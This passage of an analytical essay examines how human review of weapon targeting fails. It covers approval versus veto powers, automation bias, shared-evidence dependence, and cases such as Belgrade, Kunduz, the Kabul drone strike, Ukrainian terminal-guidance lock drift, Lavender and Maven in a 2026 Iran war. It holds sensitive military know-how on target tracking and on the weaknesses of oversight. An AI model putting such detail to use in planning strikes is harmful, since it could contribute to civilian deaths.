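With enough time, the careful reviewer would do equally well with the power to approve engagements or the power to stop them. When time runs short, requiring approval leads to more missed targets, while a power to stop allows more wrong engagements. Suppose the reviewer has time for only half the nominations. If each one needs approval, the rest lapse, and the force makes 2 or 3 wrong engagements in about 11, the same 21 per cent as before, but misses 11 of the 20 real targets in the area. If the reviewer instead has a power to stop, the unreviewed nominations go ahead, and the force makes 27 wrong engagements but misses only one or two targets. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles may have good reason to prefer wrong engagements to missed targets, but that preference is much harder to defend for a strike on a parked lorry.

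The base rate, or the share of vehicles that are targets, can affect the error rate more than human review does. When half of the 1,000 vehicles are targets, 5 per cent of engagements are wrong without any check, compared with 21 per cent with a careful reviewer when targets are rare. A comparison of an unsupervised weapon in an empty strait with human-approved strikes in a town therefore mostly reflects the difference between the two places.

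Nor does the reviewer's approval rate stay put when the software changes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), on automation bias among American military cadets and the public, cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera. They found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update halves the wrong labels from 49 to about 25, and the careful reviewer, who now trusts the program more, rejects 80 per cent of them instead of 90. About 5 wrong engagements get through, exactly as before the update. (The size of the effect in real crews is a separate matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.)

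### What makes a check independent

The multiplication is valid only if the approval rate is measured on the software's actual mistakes. An army might test its reviewers on a random mixture of buses and tanks and find that they reject 90 per cent of the buses. But the 49 wrongly labelled vehicles are the ones among the 980 that looked most like targets in the sensor's picture, so a fair number of them will probably fool a person too.

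Reliability engineers have a rough way of allowing for this. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the equations, which date from a handbook on errors in nuclear plants and have been in use for more than four decades. If someone fails at a task with probability *k* when nothing else has gone wrong, an earlier failure raises this to:

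- (1 + 19*k*) / 20 under low dependence
- (1 + 6*k*) / 7 under moderate dependence
- (1 + *k*) / 2 under high dependence
- 1 under complete dependence

A reviewer who would miss 10 per cent of the machine's errors when judging independently misses 14.5 per cent if their judgement has low dependence on the machine's, 23 per cent if dependence is moderate, 55 per cent if it is high and 100 per cent if it is complete. Of the 49 wrong labels, about 7, 11, 27 or all 49 then become wrong engagements. High dependence leads to as many wrong engagements as giving an independent reviewer no time to check half the cases.

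The equations describe two consecutive human actions, so applying them to software followed by a person is an analogy. Their weights also never had a documented basis. When Yang and Park estimated the dependence between pairs of actions by student operators on a reactor simulator, their example estimates ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, and each rested on one or two occasions when both actions failed. The direction of the effect is believable, but the 55 per cent figure is too uncertain to use in planning a strike cell.

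In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) better explain where the dependence comes from. They treat evidence as a set of cues, some of which the person and the machine share. Consulting the machine never makes a person who combines the cues correctly less accurate. But if the machine already has all the person's cues, the pair is no more accurate than the machine alone, however carefully the person thinks.

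An officer who sees only a marker on a map and a score of 0.9 has little basis for checking the program's identification. An officer who also sees the picture can check it better, because people have knowledge that the software lacks. They may know that it is harvest time, and they can recognise a combine harvester even if the program has no class for one. But if a thermal image shows only a warm rectangle, the officer has to guess from the same limited image the program used.

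People who overlook the shared evidence count it twice, and Kong and colleagues show that a more capable machine can then make the pair *less* accurate. The loss may be small. By their formula, a person who is right 90 per cent of the time falls to about 89 after full-weight advice from a machine that has half the person's cues and no others. The greater danger, it seems, is believing that two checks took place when there was only one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, in which people take agreement between themselves and the machine for independent corroboration. (They can also err the other way. In data on 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the chatbot's information about a quarter of the weight it deserved.)

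The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 shows how several checks can miss the same error when they rely on the same information. No recognition software was involved. According to *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), the CIA director's testimony to Congress, an intelligence officer had the street address of a Yugoslav military supply agency and needed its coordinates. He used a land-navigation method that led him to the embassy, some 300 metres from the right building. Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the target without asking how he had located it. Reviewers at the military's European command and at the Joint Staff then compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made from the same information. "Such a circular process did not uncover the original error", Tenet said. A search for sensitive buildings nearby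 also failed, because every database still listed the embassy at its old address, four miles away.

The only person who raised a doubt was an intelligence officer outside the process. He heard of the target by chance and remembered from years before that the agency's headquarters was a block away, so he telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. He then found information that supported his memory, but left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he called again on the day of the bombing, the aircraft was already on its way, and the people he reached thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target. In the formula, he had a high *d* because his knowledge was separate, but a low *w* because he had no role in the process. Hamre (1999), then deputy defence secretary, told the same hearing that he knew of no other strike in the campaign that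 had failed in this way.

A second analyst watching the same feed can catch a lapse of attention, but catching an error in the feed itself requires another source, such as a thermal camera where radar made the first identification, or someone who knows the street. The order in which operators see information also matters. According to the model in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), an operator who has just seen an alert should require less evidence before agreeing with it. This is sensible only if the alert adds something to what the operator is about to look at. One known remedy, listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Beyond AI advice* reports higher accuracy when the human and machine judgments stay separate until someone combines them.

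### Errors that repeat

The formulas so far treat each engagement separately, but a fault that causes one wrong engagement may also cause the next. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) bases its case for keeping a person in the loop on this risk. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, grants that autonomous weapons might fail less often than weapons under human control, and that the person will not necessarily prevent a failure. He is concerned with the harm that a failing weapon can do before anyone corrects it, which he calls damage potential. It depends on the warhead and the kind of target, the time from failure to correction, the speed of engagements, the ammunition on board and the weapon's reach.

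If a faulty weapon makes one engagement every 10 seconds and its crew needs 60 seconds to notice the fault and halt it, it will make six wrong engagements, or four if it carries only four missiles. A weapon that needs approval for each engagement will make one before somebody has to decide again. A weapon that fails less often can therefore still make more wrong engagements in total. Suppose the weapon that fires without approval fails on one mission in 500 and makes six wrong engagements each time, while the one that needs approval fails on one mission in 100 and makes one. Over 1,000 missions, the first would make 12 wrong engagements on average and the second 10.

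Scharre compares four weapons that home in on enemy radars, and supposes that all four have the same seeker with the same fault:

- The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. It can hit a wrong object only if one comes into the seeker's view in that time.
- The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is likelier to come across something to mistake for a radar. It can still hit only one thing.
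- A hypothetical drone that asks a person to approve each target carries about the same risk as the HARM.
- A hypothetical drone that doesn't ask could go on firing at wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

In Scharre's argument, a person acts as a circuit breaker between one engagement and the next. His evidence from combat is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. He argues that it might have shot down many more if its crews had been unable to halt it.

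A pause between engagements helps only if somebody has learned that the last one was a mistake, and people can persist in a mistake for a long time. In October 2015 the crew of an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, believing it to be a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. The crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes beforehand and fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*. CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region, found that neither the crew nor the troops on the ground realised the error while the gunship was firing. By CENTCOM's timeline, the firing began at about 2:08 a.m. and the first warnings reached American officials at about 2:19. The message then went through several levels of command before the ground commander halted the attack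 at about 2:38.

The Kunduz attack was a long attack on one building, whereas in Gaza in April 2024, Israeli forces acting on a single mistake hit three vehicles of a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in turn, killing seven people. According to Al-Monitor's (2024) report on an Australian inquiry, the mistake arose when the Israelis, watching through a surveillance drone, saw guns that belonged to the convoy's security staff. The attackers had a chance to reconsider after hitting the first vehicle and again after the second.

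These cases weaken the claim that human control stops an error after one engagement, but they do less to weaken Scharre's larger claim about scale. He thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield will make exactly the same mistake, whereas a flaw in one weapon's software is likely to be in every copy. In both Kunduz and Gaza, a small group of people made the error, and other crews did not repeat it that night.

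But the protection comes from people judging separately, and a shared program can undermine that independence. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) warns that a systematically flawed AI can lead many operators into the same error because they no longer judge independently. The judgments of a hundred officers approving nominations from one program are less independent than those of a hundred officers observing targets through binoculars. How much less depends on what each officer can see or find out beyond the nomination.

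Identical weapons with the same flaw fail together only if they all meet the conditions that trigger it. A program that mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks endangers farmers only when there is snow. If 20 of the weapons in the example had the same flaw, they would make at most 120 wrong engagements, and that many only if all 20 met the trigger and each crew needed its full 60 seconds. But an enemy who discovers the trigger can deliberately present it to all of them.

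The ammunition on board also limits how many wrong engagements a weapon can make. A Harpy can make only one. But an army that launches a hundred Harpies in one evening may be unable to call them back, and a fault they share could then cause up to a hundred wrong engagements. Launching ten at a time, and finding out what each batch hit before launching the next, would limit that number to ten but slow the attack.

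## Weapons that attack only what a person has picked

A person steers and fires a remotely operated weapon from a distance, usually by watching its video. No program proposes the target, so a mistaken attack usually begins with people misreading the video or already believing something false about what it shows.

### What the operator sees

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone that crews fly by satellite link, can watch a place for hours from several kilometres away, but the crew has to choose between a wide view and a detailed one. Suppose the camera is 5 kilometres from a courtyard and its picture is 1,920 pixels across. With a field of view of 10 degrees, the picture covers about 875 metres, and an adult's shoulders, half a metre wide from above, fill one pixel. At 1 degree, the shoulders fill 11 pixels and a small child's fill about 7. By Johnson's figures, the crew has a better than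 even chance of recognising the adult as a person at 1 degree, and a slightly worse than even chance with the child. But the picture now covers only 87 metres, so the crew can't see people approaching from the next street until they enter it.

A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so the video reaches the crew at least that late, and their commands take as long to return. Compressing the video adds more delay. A car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 7 metres in half a second, so delay is more likely to make a shot inaccurate than to make the crew attack the wrong target. It also leaves the crew less time to react to a passer-by.

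First-person-view (FPV) drones, the small quadcopters that both sides in Ukraine fly into their targets, send video with hardly any delay, but the picture is poor because pilots need a wide view to steer. If a camera's 120-degree view is 640 pixels wide, a car 500 metres away is about three pixels long and one pixel high. By Johnson's figures, the pilot would have an even chance of recognising it as a car at 57 metres, two seconds before impact at 100 kilometres an hour. By then the video may have broken up because of jamming or because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

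Somebody else has often identified the target before the FPV pilot sees it. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) describes FPV drones working alongside spotter drones. The pilot has to find, among a few blurred pixels, the object that another person saw in a better picture, and may pick the wrong one.

A Reaper strike splits the work among more people. One person flies the drone, another runs the camera, analysts elsewhere watch the same video and type what they see into a chat, and a commander gives the order, often with a lawyer's advice. The person who pulls the trigger may have had little part in deciding who the target is.

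### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Near the end of the American evacuation of Kabul, a team watched a car for eight hours, decided that it carried a bomb and destroyed it, killing ten civilians. The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises the findings of a classified report on the strike by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the service's inspector general. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, had already given a timeline of the strike in a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) published.

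Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. In the 36 hours before the strike, McKenzie said, American leaders at the airport and in the strike cell, the team in charge of the strike, received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. Many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a compound in the city, and up to six Reapers were watching it that morning. At 8:52 a white Corolla pulled up there, carrying Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

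The drones followed the car for the rest of the day. The next table shows how the watchers interpreted what they saw, based on McKenzie's account, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

| What the cameras showed | How the Americans read it | What it was |
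|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla stops at the suspect compound | The car from the intelligence | The commonest kind of car in Afghanistan |
| Its occupants collect a bag | A link to the airport attack, which had involved a computer bag | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| Men unload bags and jugs at a second compound | Apparently a match for a report, received at about that time, of an Islamic State leader dropping off supplies | The office of Ahmadi's aid organisation |
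| Men load the boot, "gingerly" | Explosives | Containers of water |
| A man walks up to the parked car | A fellow attacker | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
| A fireball follows the missile's impact | Explosives in the car going off | Most likely a propane tank behind the car |

Said attributed much of this to confirmation bias, the tendency to take each new fact as support for what one already believes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in 100 cars stopping at the compound belongs to an attacker. The watchers then see four things, such as the bag and the jugs, each twice as common among attackers as among everyone else. The odds that the car belongs to an attacker rise from 1:99 to 16:99, a chance of about 14 per cent. If the watchers instead treat each sign as ten times as common among attackers, they arrive at 99 per cent. They can make this error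 without inventing or ignoring any facts if they forget how often innocent people carry bags. Said recommended a "red team" to argue the other side, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

McKenzie maintained in September that the Islamic State had used the compound, and said that rockets came from there the next day. Said concluded in November that the intelligence had probably been sound, and that the mistake was tying it to that house and car. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that American forces never found the Corolla that the intelligence was about.

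At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into the courtyard of Ahmadi's family home, about three kilometres from the airport. At 4:53 a Hellfire missile hit it. The strike cell believed two men were there, but the missile killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists a two-year-old among the dead.

Said found a child on the video from two minutes before launch. Nobody in the strike cell had noticed, and he told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious". Just Security cites his later comments that four adults and two children were in view nine seconds before launch. Trees and an overhang limited the camera's view, according to an earlier military inquiry quoted by Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian harm. CIA analysts reportedly had signs that children were present, but they sat elsewhere and their warning didn't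 reach the operators in time. The teams running the drones could give the strike cell in Qatar extra context only through a secure chat.

The watchers had tracked the car for eight hours, and McKenzie said that "this was not a rushed strike". But by his own timings, the car had been in the courtyard for only about two minutes when the missile hit. The watchers had collected evidence about the people in the car, but almost none about who lived at the house where it stopped.

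People picked this target, discussed it and fired, which is as much human selection as any of the four arrangements provides. The strike therefore shows that human selection does not rule out wrong engagements. Sources disagree about how representative it is. Said warned against generalising from a hurried act of self-defence, for which the rules reportedly required only "reasonable certainty" instead of the "near certainty" required for many other strikes. Just Security's article replies that the military had spent two decades refining its targeting methods, so the flaws probably extend beyond this one strike.

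### Civilian deaths in other strikes

Files from the air campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria support Just Security's argument. Airwars reviewed more than a thousand of the military's own assessments of civilian harm and published a selection. In Raqqa in December 2016, coalition forces watched a building for six hours, believed that the people there were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians. In Ramadi in November 2015, they saw a person dragging "an unknown heavy object". Reviewers who later played the video on a 62-inch high-definition television saw that the object was a smaller person. This was a child, who was killed in the strike. In May 2017, the coalition attacked a vehicle because of its speed and killed two children.

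Airwars picked these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they show that such misreadings recurred but not how often. Airwars also compiled more systematic totals, and by 2023 it had counted at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the coalition's actions, while the coalition had admitted to 1,437.

Both totals cover everything the coalition did, including strikes by crewed aircraft, and neither comes with a count of engagements, so they can't give a rate of wrong engagements by drones. They also combine mistaken identity with harm to bystanders. In Hawija, for example, at least 70 civilians died in a strike that set off secondary explosions, which is a different failure from mistaking a child for a heavy object. The gap between the totals shows how much the count depends on who investigates. The coalition learned of many of the incidents it admitted from Airwars. In Kabul, Central Command acknowledged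 possible civilian casualties within about six hours, but the military kept defending its choice of target for more than two weeks, partly because it took the fireball as proof of a bomb.

### Weapons that finish the attack themselves

A person can also pick the target and leave the last part of the attack to the weapon. Many Hellfire missiles follow a spot of laser light that somebody holds on the target, so the crew can still divert the missile by moving the spot to empty ground. A pilot flies a drone with automatic terminal guidance towards the target and locks on, and from then on the drone steers itself as a fire-and-forget weapon.

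In Ukraine, the main purpose of this guidance is to get past jamming, which cuts the radio link when the pilot needs it most. One module, the TFL-1, guides an FPV drone over its final 400 to 500 metres (Velhan, *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*). FPV drones have had such guidance on a large scale since 2025. Fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026 (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*).

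The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes the basic technique as storing an image of the target and locking onto it even if the target moves. In a typical tracker, the pilot marks an object and the software stores that patch of the picture. In each new frame, the software searches near the last position for the best match and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. Because the object looks larger and its angle changes as the drone approaches, the software keeps replacing the stored image with its latest match.

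That replacement also allows the lock to pass to another object. If a car drives behind a tree, the best match in the next frame may be a second car coming out on the other side. The software then stores the second car's image and follows that car, matching it as closely as it matched the first. Low contrast can cause a similar error, because the stored image may gradually take in pieces of the background. After trials, the commander of a Ukrainian drone unit said that the target "needed to be highly distinguishable from the background", according to Euromaidan Press (2025), which summarised a report by David Hambling in *Forbes*. Soldiers in woodland were hard to track, and summer made it harder to acquire any target.

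Some guidance software has also learnt what likely targets look like. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told the Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder in November 2025 that his system had trained on images of motorcycles, cars and so on. If he sets the aim point while two or three kilometres from a car, the system adjusts to the car by itself. This helps a pilot who meant that car. If the pilot meant a dugout beside the road, the same correction could move the attack to a vehicle that nobody had selected. (Mex described the function as an advantage and mentioned no such case.)

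Russian crews seem to have distrusted the target lock on their Lancet loitering munitions for a time. Breaking Defense cited an analysis of videos from early 2024 which suggested that crews had switched it off. A year later, Hambling reported that the problems seemed to have been solved and that crews used the lock in about a third of attacks.

Once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack, so *w* in the earlier formula, the chance that there is time to intervene, is zero. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, enough time for a person to walk 25 metres or a bus to drive 250. From two kilometres away, the drone needs 72 seconds, and the bus can cover a kilometre. The pilot also loses the best view of the target, which comes at the end of the flight. With the wide-angle camera described above, a car grows from 3 pixels long at 500 metres to about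 27 at 50 metres. A pilot with a working link might recognise an ambulance in the last two seconds and swerve, but a locked drone that has lost its link will hit it.

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A weapon with no link to the operator can only end the engagement. The rule is hard to apply when a lock has passed to another car, because the software still has a good match and detects no error.

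The check before the pilot hands over control therefore has to catch nearly every mistake. A *New York Times* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes one such check. A Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, was about to attack a Russian drone team in a building with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Before Lipa locked on, his navigator looked at the camera's image and then at a digital map, and agreed that they had found the right building. A second person with a map can catch a mix-up between two buildings but can't tell whether civilians have recently moved into the right one.

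Terminal guidance can also prevent some harm by helping a jammed drone reach its target. Without it, the drone may crash anywhere with its explosives on board, including into a house near the target.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The published hit rates come mostly from officials, manufacturers and military units, who have reasons to present them favourably. The Christian Science Monitor reported a Ukrainian official's estimates from July 2024. CSIS based its figures on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Euromaidan Press repeats a claim by developers. DroneXL (2026) takes its figure for Schmidt's drones from the *New York Times*. *Modeling the Lethality* gives a range from Ukrainian sources but calls the data fragmentary.

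| Reported by | Date | Without automatic guidance | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | July 2024 | 30–50%; new pilots as low as 10% | About 80%, as a prediction |
| Euromaidan Press | March 2025 | No figure from developers | 80% |
| CSIS | 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| DroneXL | January 2026 | No figure | Over 70% |
| *Modeling the Lethality* | May 2026 | 20–50%, for FPV drones in general | No figure |

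The figures all show that the guidance helps, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. CSIS says that it makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits its own ranges only if unguided drones succeed about 20 per cent of the time. If they succeed 10 per cent of the time, the gain would be seven- or eightfold. The commander quoted by Euromaidan Press disputed that the software outperforms people at all, saying that a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment can also reach 80 per cent. Much of the gain probably comes from defeating jamming and making up for inexperience. "Success" is also loosely defined, as CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular point of the target.

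Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the clearest published test in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven companies each had up to three attempts. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies hit it at least twice and passed. The ministry also reports that successful strikes with this kind of guidance increased tenfold in less than a year.

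Three attempts are very few, because a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing such a test. The published scenario also has only one vehicle, so the drones had no civilian car to confuse it with.

All these figures measure whether a drone reached the object it was steering for, not whether anybody should have attacked that object. Suppose pilots pick 100 vehicles, 10 of them civilian, and send one drone at each. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, the drones hit one or two civilian vehicles. At 75 per cent, they hit seven or eight. In both cases, 10 per cent of the vehicles hit are civilian, because better guidance makes the pilots' bad choices more effective along with their good ones. Without the guidance, the pilots would probably have sent more drones after the vehicles they missed, which would narrow the difference, but each miss would also have given somebody another chance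 to check the target. If the people recording hits count any burning vehicle, a lock that shifts to the wrong car may even raise the hit rate.

Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, nearly a third of them on personnel, according to DroneXL (2026). Video can show that a drone hit someone, but often not who it was. A hit also does not always disable the target. In an illustrative calculation in *Modeling the Lethality*, 72 per cent of FPV drones hit an armoured vehicle under easy conditions, but only 50 per cent put it out of action.

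### When the chosen target is a group

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks. Just Security's article on the Pentagon's definitions describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation its reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may look for them one by one.

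There is a fair argument that a swarm sent to attack a tank formation may still attack those tanks after they scatter, since the commander chose them and they are no less lawful as targets for having split up. But a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. A camera can identify a tank but can't show whether it belonged to the formation. If ten tanks scatter among five others, and the swarm finds and attacks all fifteen, a third of its targets are ones that nobody selected, and some of those might be friendly.

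In practice the swarm would then be attacking a type of tank instead of a specific target group, so it would have become an autonomous weapon on the way without any change to its software. This wouldn't happen if another drone had kept each tank in view since the commander's decision, or if there were no other tanks in the area. Whether a group is specific enough seems to depend less on how the order describes it than on whether the weapon can still tell the group's members from everything else when it arrives, but the directive doesn't include this test. Just Security adds that if the swarm broke the law, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

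Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, was also near the line between weapons that attack only what a person has picked and weapons that choose targets themselves. Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. Each drone could then correct its course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with its camera, and detonate on impact.

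If an operator marked one bomber and the drone flew to it, this was ordinary terminal guidance. An operator who marked a row of bombers and let the drone choose among them still selected a specific target group. But if an operator only sent the drone to the airfield to attack whatever looked like a bomber, the drone selected the target. Just Security's description of the operators' role suggests one of the first two cases, but it covers only what the drones could do, not how often they used each function.

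The question also mattered less at the airfields than it would elsewhere, because bombers are large, stationary and look like little else. A drone that picked the wrong one from a row would still hit a bomber, while one that picked the wrong lorry on a public road could hit civilians.

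## Software that proposes targets for a person to approve

An operator who marks a bomber on a screen has at least gone looking for one. When software draws up the list, the person starts from a finished proposal and has to find a reason to say no. Armies want such software because they collect more than their analysts can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its pictures, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

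### From data to a strike

Software can nominate targets from pictures or from records. A recognition program marks an object in a picture and labels it, for example as a launcher. Other software searches phone data, reports or a database of buildings for people and places that fit a description, and may nominate a building that nobody has looked at for years.

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of its Maven Smart System, as CSIS describes them, a yellow box appears around an object in satellite or drone video, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. A user then selects the object on a map, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this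 work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

A real strike involves more people than the demonstration did. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that, for fixed sites, military lawyers examine the American target list and reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack.

The reviewer sees the box, the label and the position on the map, and can open the sources behind them. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Checking one source against another is much quicker than when analysts had to fetch printouts from separate terminals, but the reviewer still has to open the second source. Approving a target means accepting the label and also judging that the object is still there, that the law allows the attack and that the expected harm to people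 nearby is acceptable, none of which the label shows.

### Lavender

The best-known program that uses records to propose people as targets is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. His article, *‘Lavender’*, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had "first-hand involvement" with such programs, according to Common Dreams.

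By their account, the program was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and searched for similar traits among the rest of Gaza's population. It gave each resident a score from 1 to 100, and the army chose the score above which a person counted as a target. At one point the list held 37,000 people. Abraham takes examples of these traits from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that he attributes to the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200. Its guide to building a similar program mentions being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often.

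Early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had marked someone. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". At that rate, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days, whereas spending 20 minutes on each would take more than four years.

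The armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks, so checking the target's sex caught the program's mistake when the name or voice was a woman's. The check couldn't catch the mistake when the program had picked a policeman, or a man with the same name and nickname as a militant. If 10 of 100 names are wrong and one of the ten belongs to a woman, 9 of the remaining 99 are still wrong after the check.

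The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, as Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI*. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position is that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions.

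The two sides may partly be describing different things, since an army can require independent examination and still have officers who skip it. But they contradict each other on what analysts did, and neither has released records that an outsider could check.

### What Lavender's 10 per cent counted

Abraham's sources said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The figure came from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed several hundred of the program's names by hand and judged that 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. Lavender's precision in that check, meaning the share of its nominations judged correct, was therefore 90 per cent.

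The sample was large enough to estimate precision, the share of listed names that were really militants. If the staff checked 400 names, random error would put the true precision between about 87 and 93 per cent. The same result gives a very low false alarm rate, because Gaza had about 2.3 million residents and 3,700 wrong names would be fewer than two in every thousand people who weren't militants. But an officer deciding whether to approve a listed name needs to know the precision, since it measures how likely that name is to be a militant's.

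A bigger problem is that the staff counted the program's choice as correct if the person had a link with Hamas, which doesn't always make someone a lawful target. Hamas also ran Gaza's ministries, and a clerk in one of them is normally a civilian. The program sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. If the staff used the same phone records as the program, they may have repeated some of its mistakes and scored them as correct.

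The figure also covers only the nomination of targets, not the strikes that follow. The Conversation describes another program, called Where's Daddy?, that alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family. Some of Abraham's sources said that the army bombed houses after the man had left. A strike on a correctly identified target can therefore miss him and kill the other people in the house.

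The 10 per cent error rate doesn't count people near the target. According to Abraham's sources, the army at times allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. In an invented case, 100 strikes on homes each kill the marked man and four relatives. If 10 of the names were wrong, the error rate is 10 per cent, but only 90 of the 500 dead, or 18 per cent, are men the army was right to mark. The relatives killed with those 90 men are not wrong engagements in the sense used here, because the intended target was a militant. Their deaths raise the separate legal question of whether the harm to civilians was excessive, which recognition rates don't measure.

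### Maven Smart System in use

Maven Smart System, a software platform made by Palantir, displays detections from Project Maven's recognition programs along with many other kinds of data. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this that it had roughly 80,000 a year later. Every American regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

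The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest test. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The number of strikes reached 13,000 over 38 days, according to Pentagon data in Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

It is less clear how many of those targets the software found. Maven's tools included Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" the first thousand or so. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Semafor reported in March that AI mainly helped with unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites came from a list that the military had compiled over decades. Much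 of the software's work on the first day was therefore probably choosing targets from that list, ranking them and matching them with weapons. People who review targets chosen this way are checking older human judgments as much as the software's new ones.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each could have had more review time than that because many people review targets at once and some of the review takes place before the war. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts could give each target about 14 minutes. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the time for review "exceedingly small" but gives no figure.

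The example of the 1,000 vehicles showed that a recognition program's precision falls as real targets become scarce, which can happen in a long campaign. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. Commanders who kept asking for the same number of nominations every day would get more and more wrong ones unless somebody raised the threshold.

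### The school at Minab

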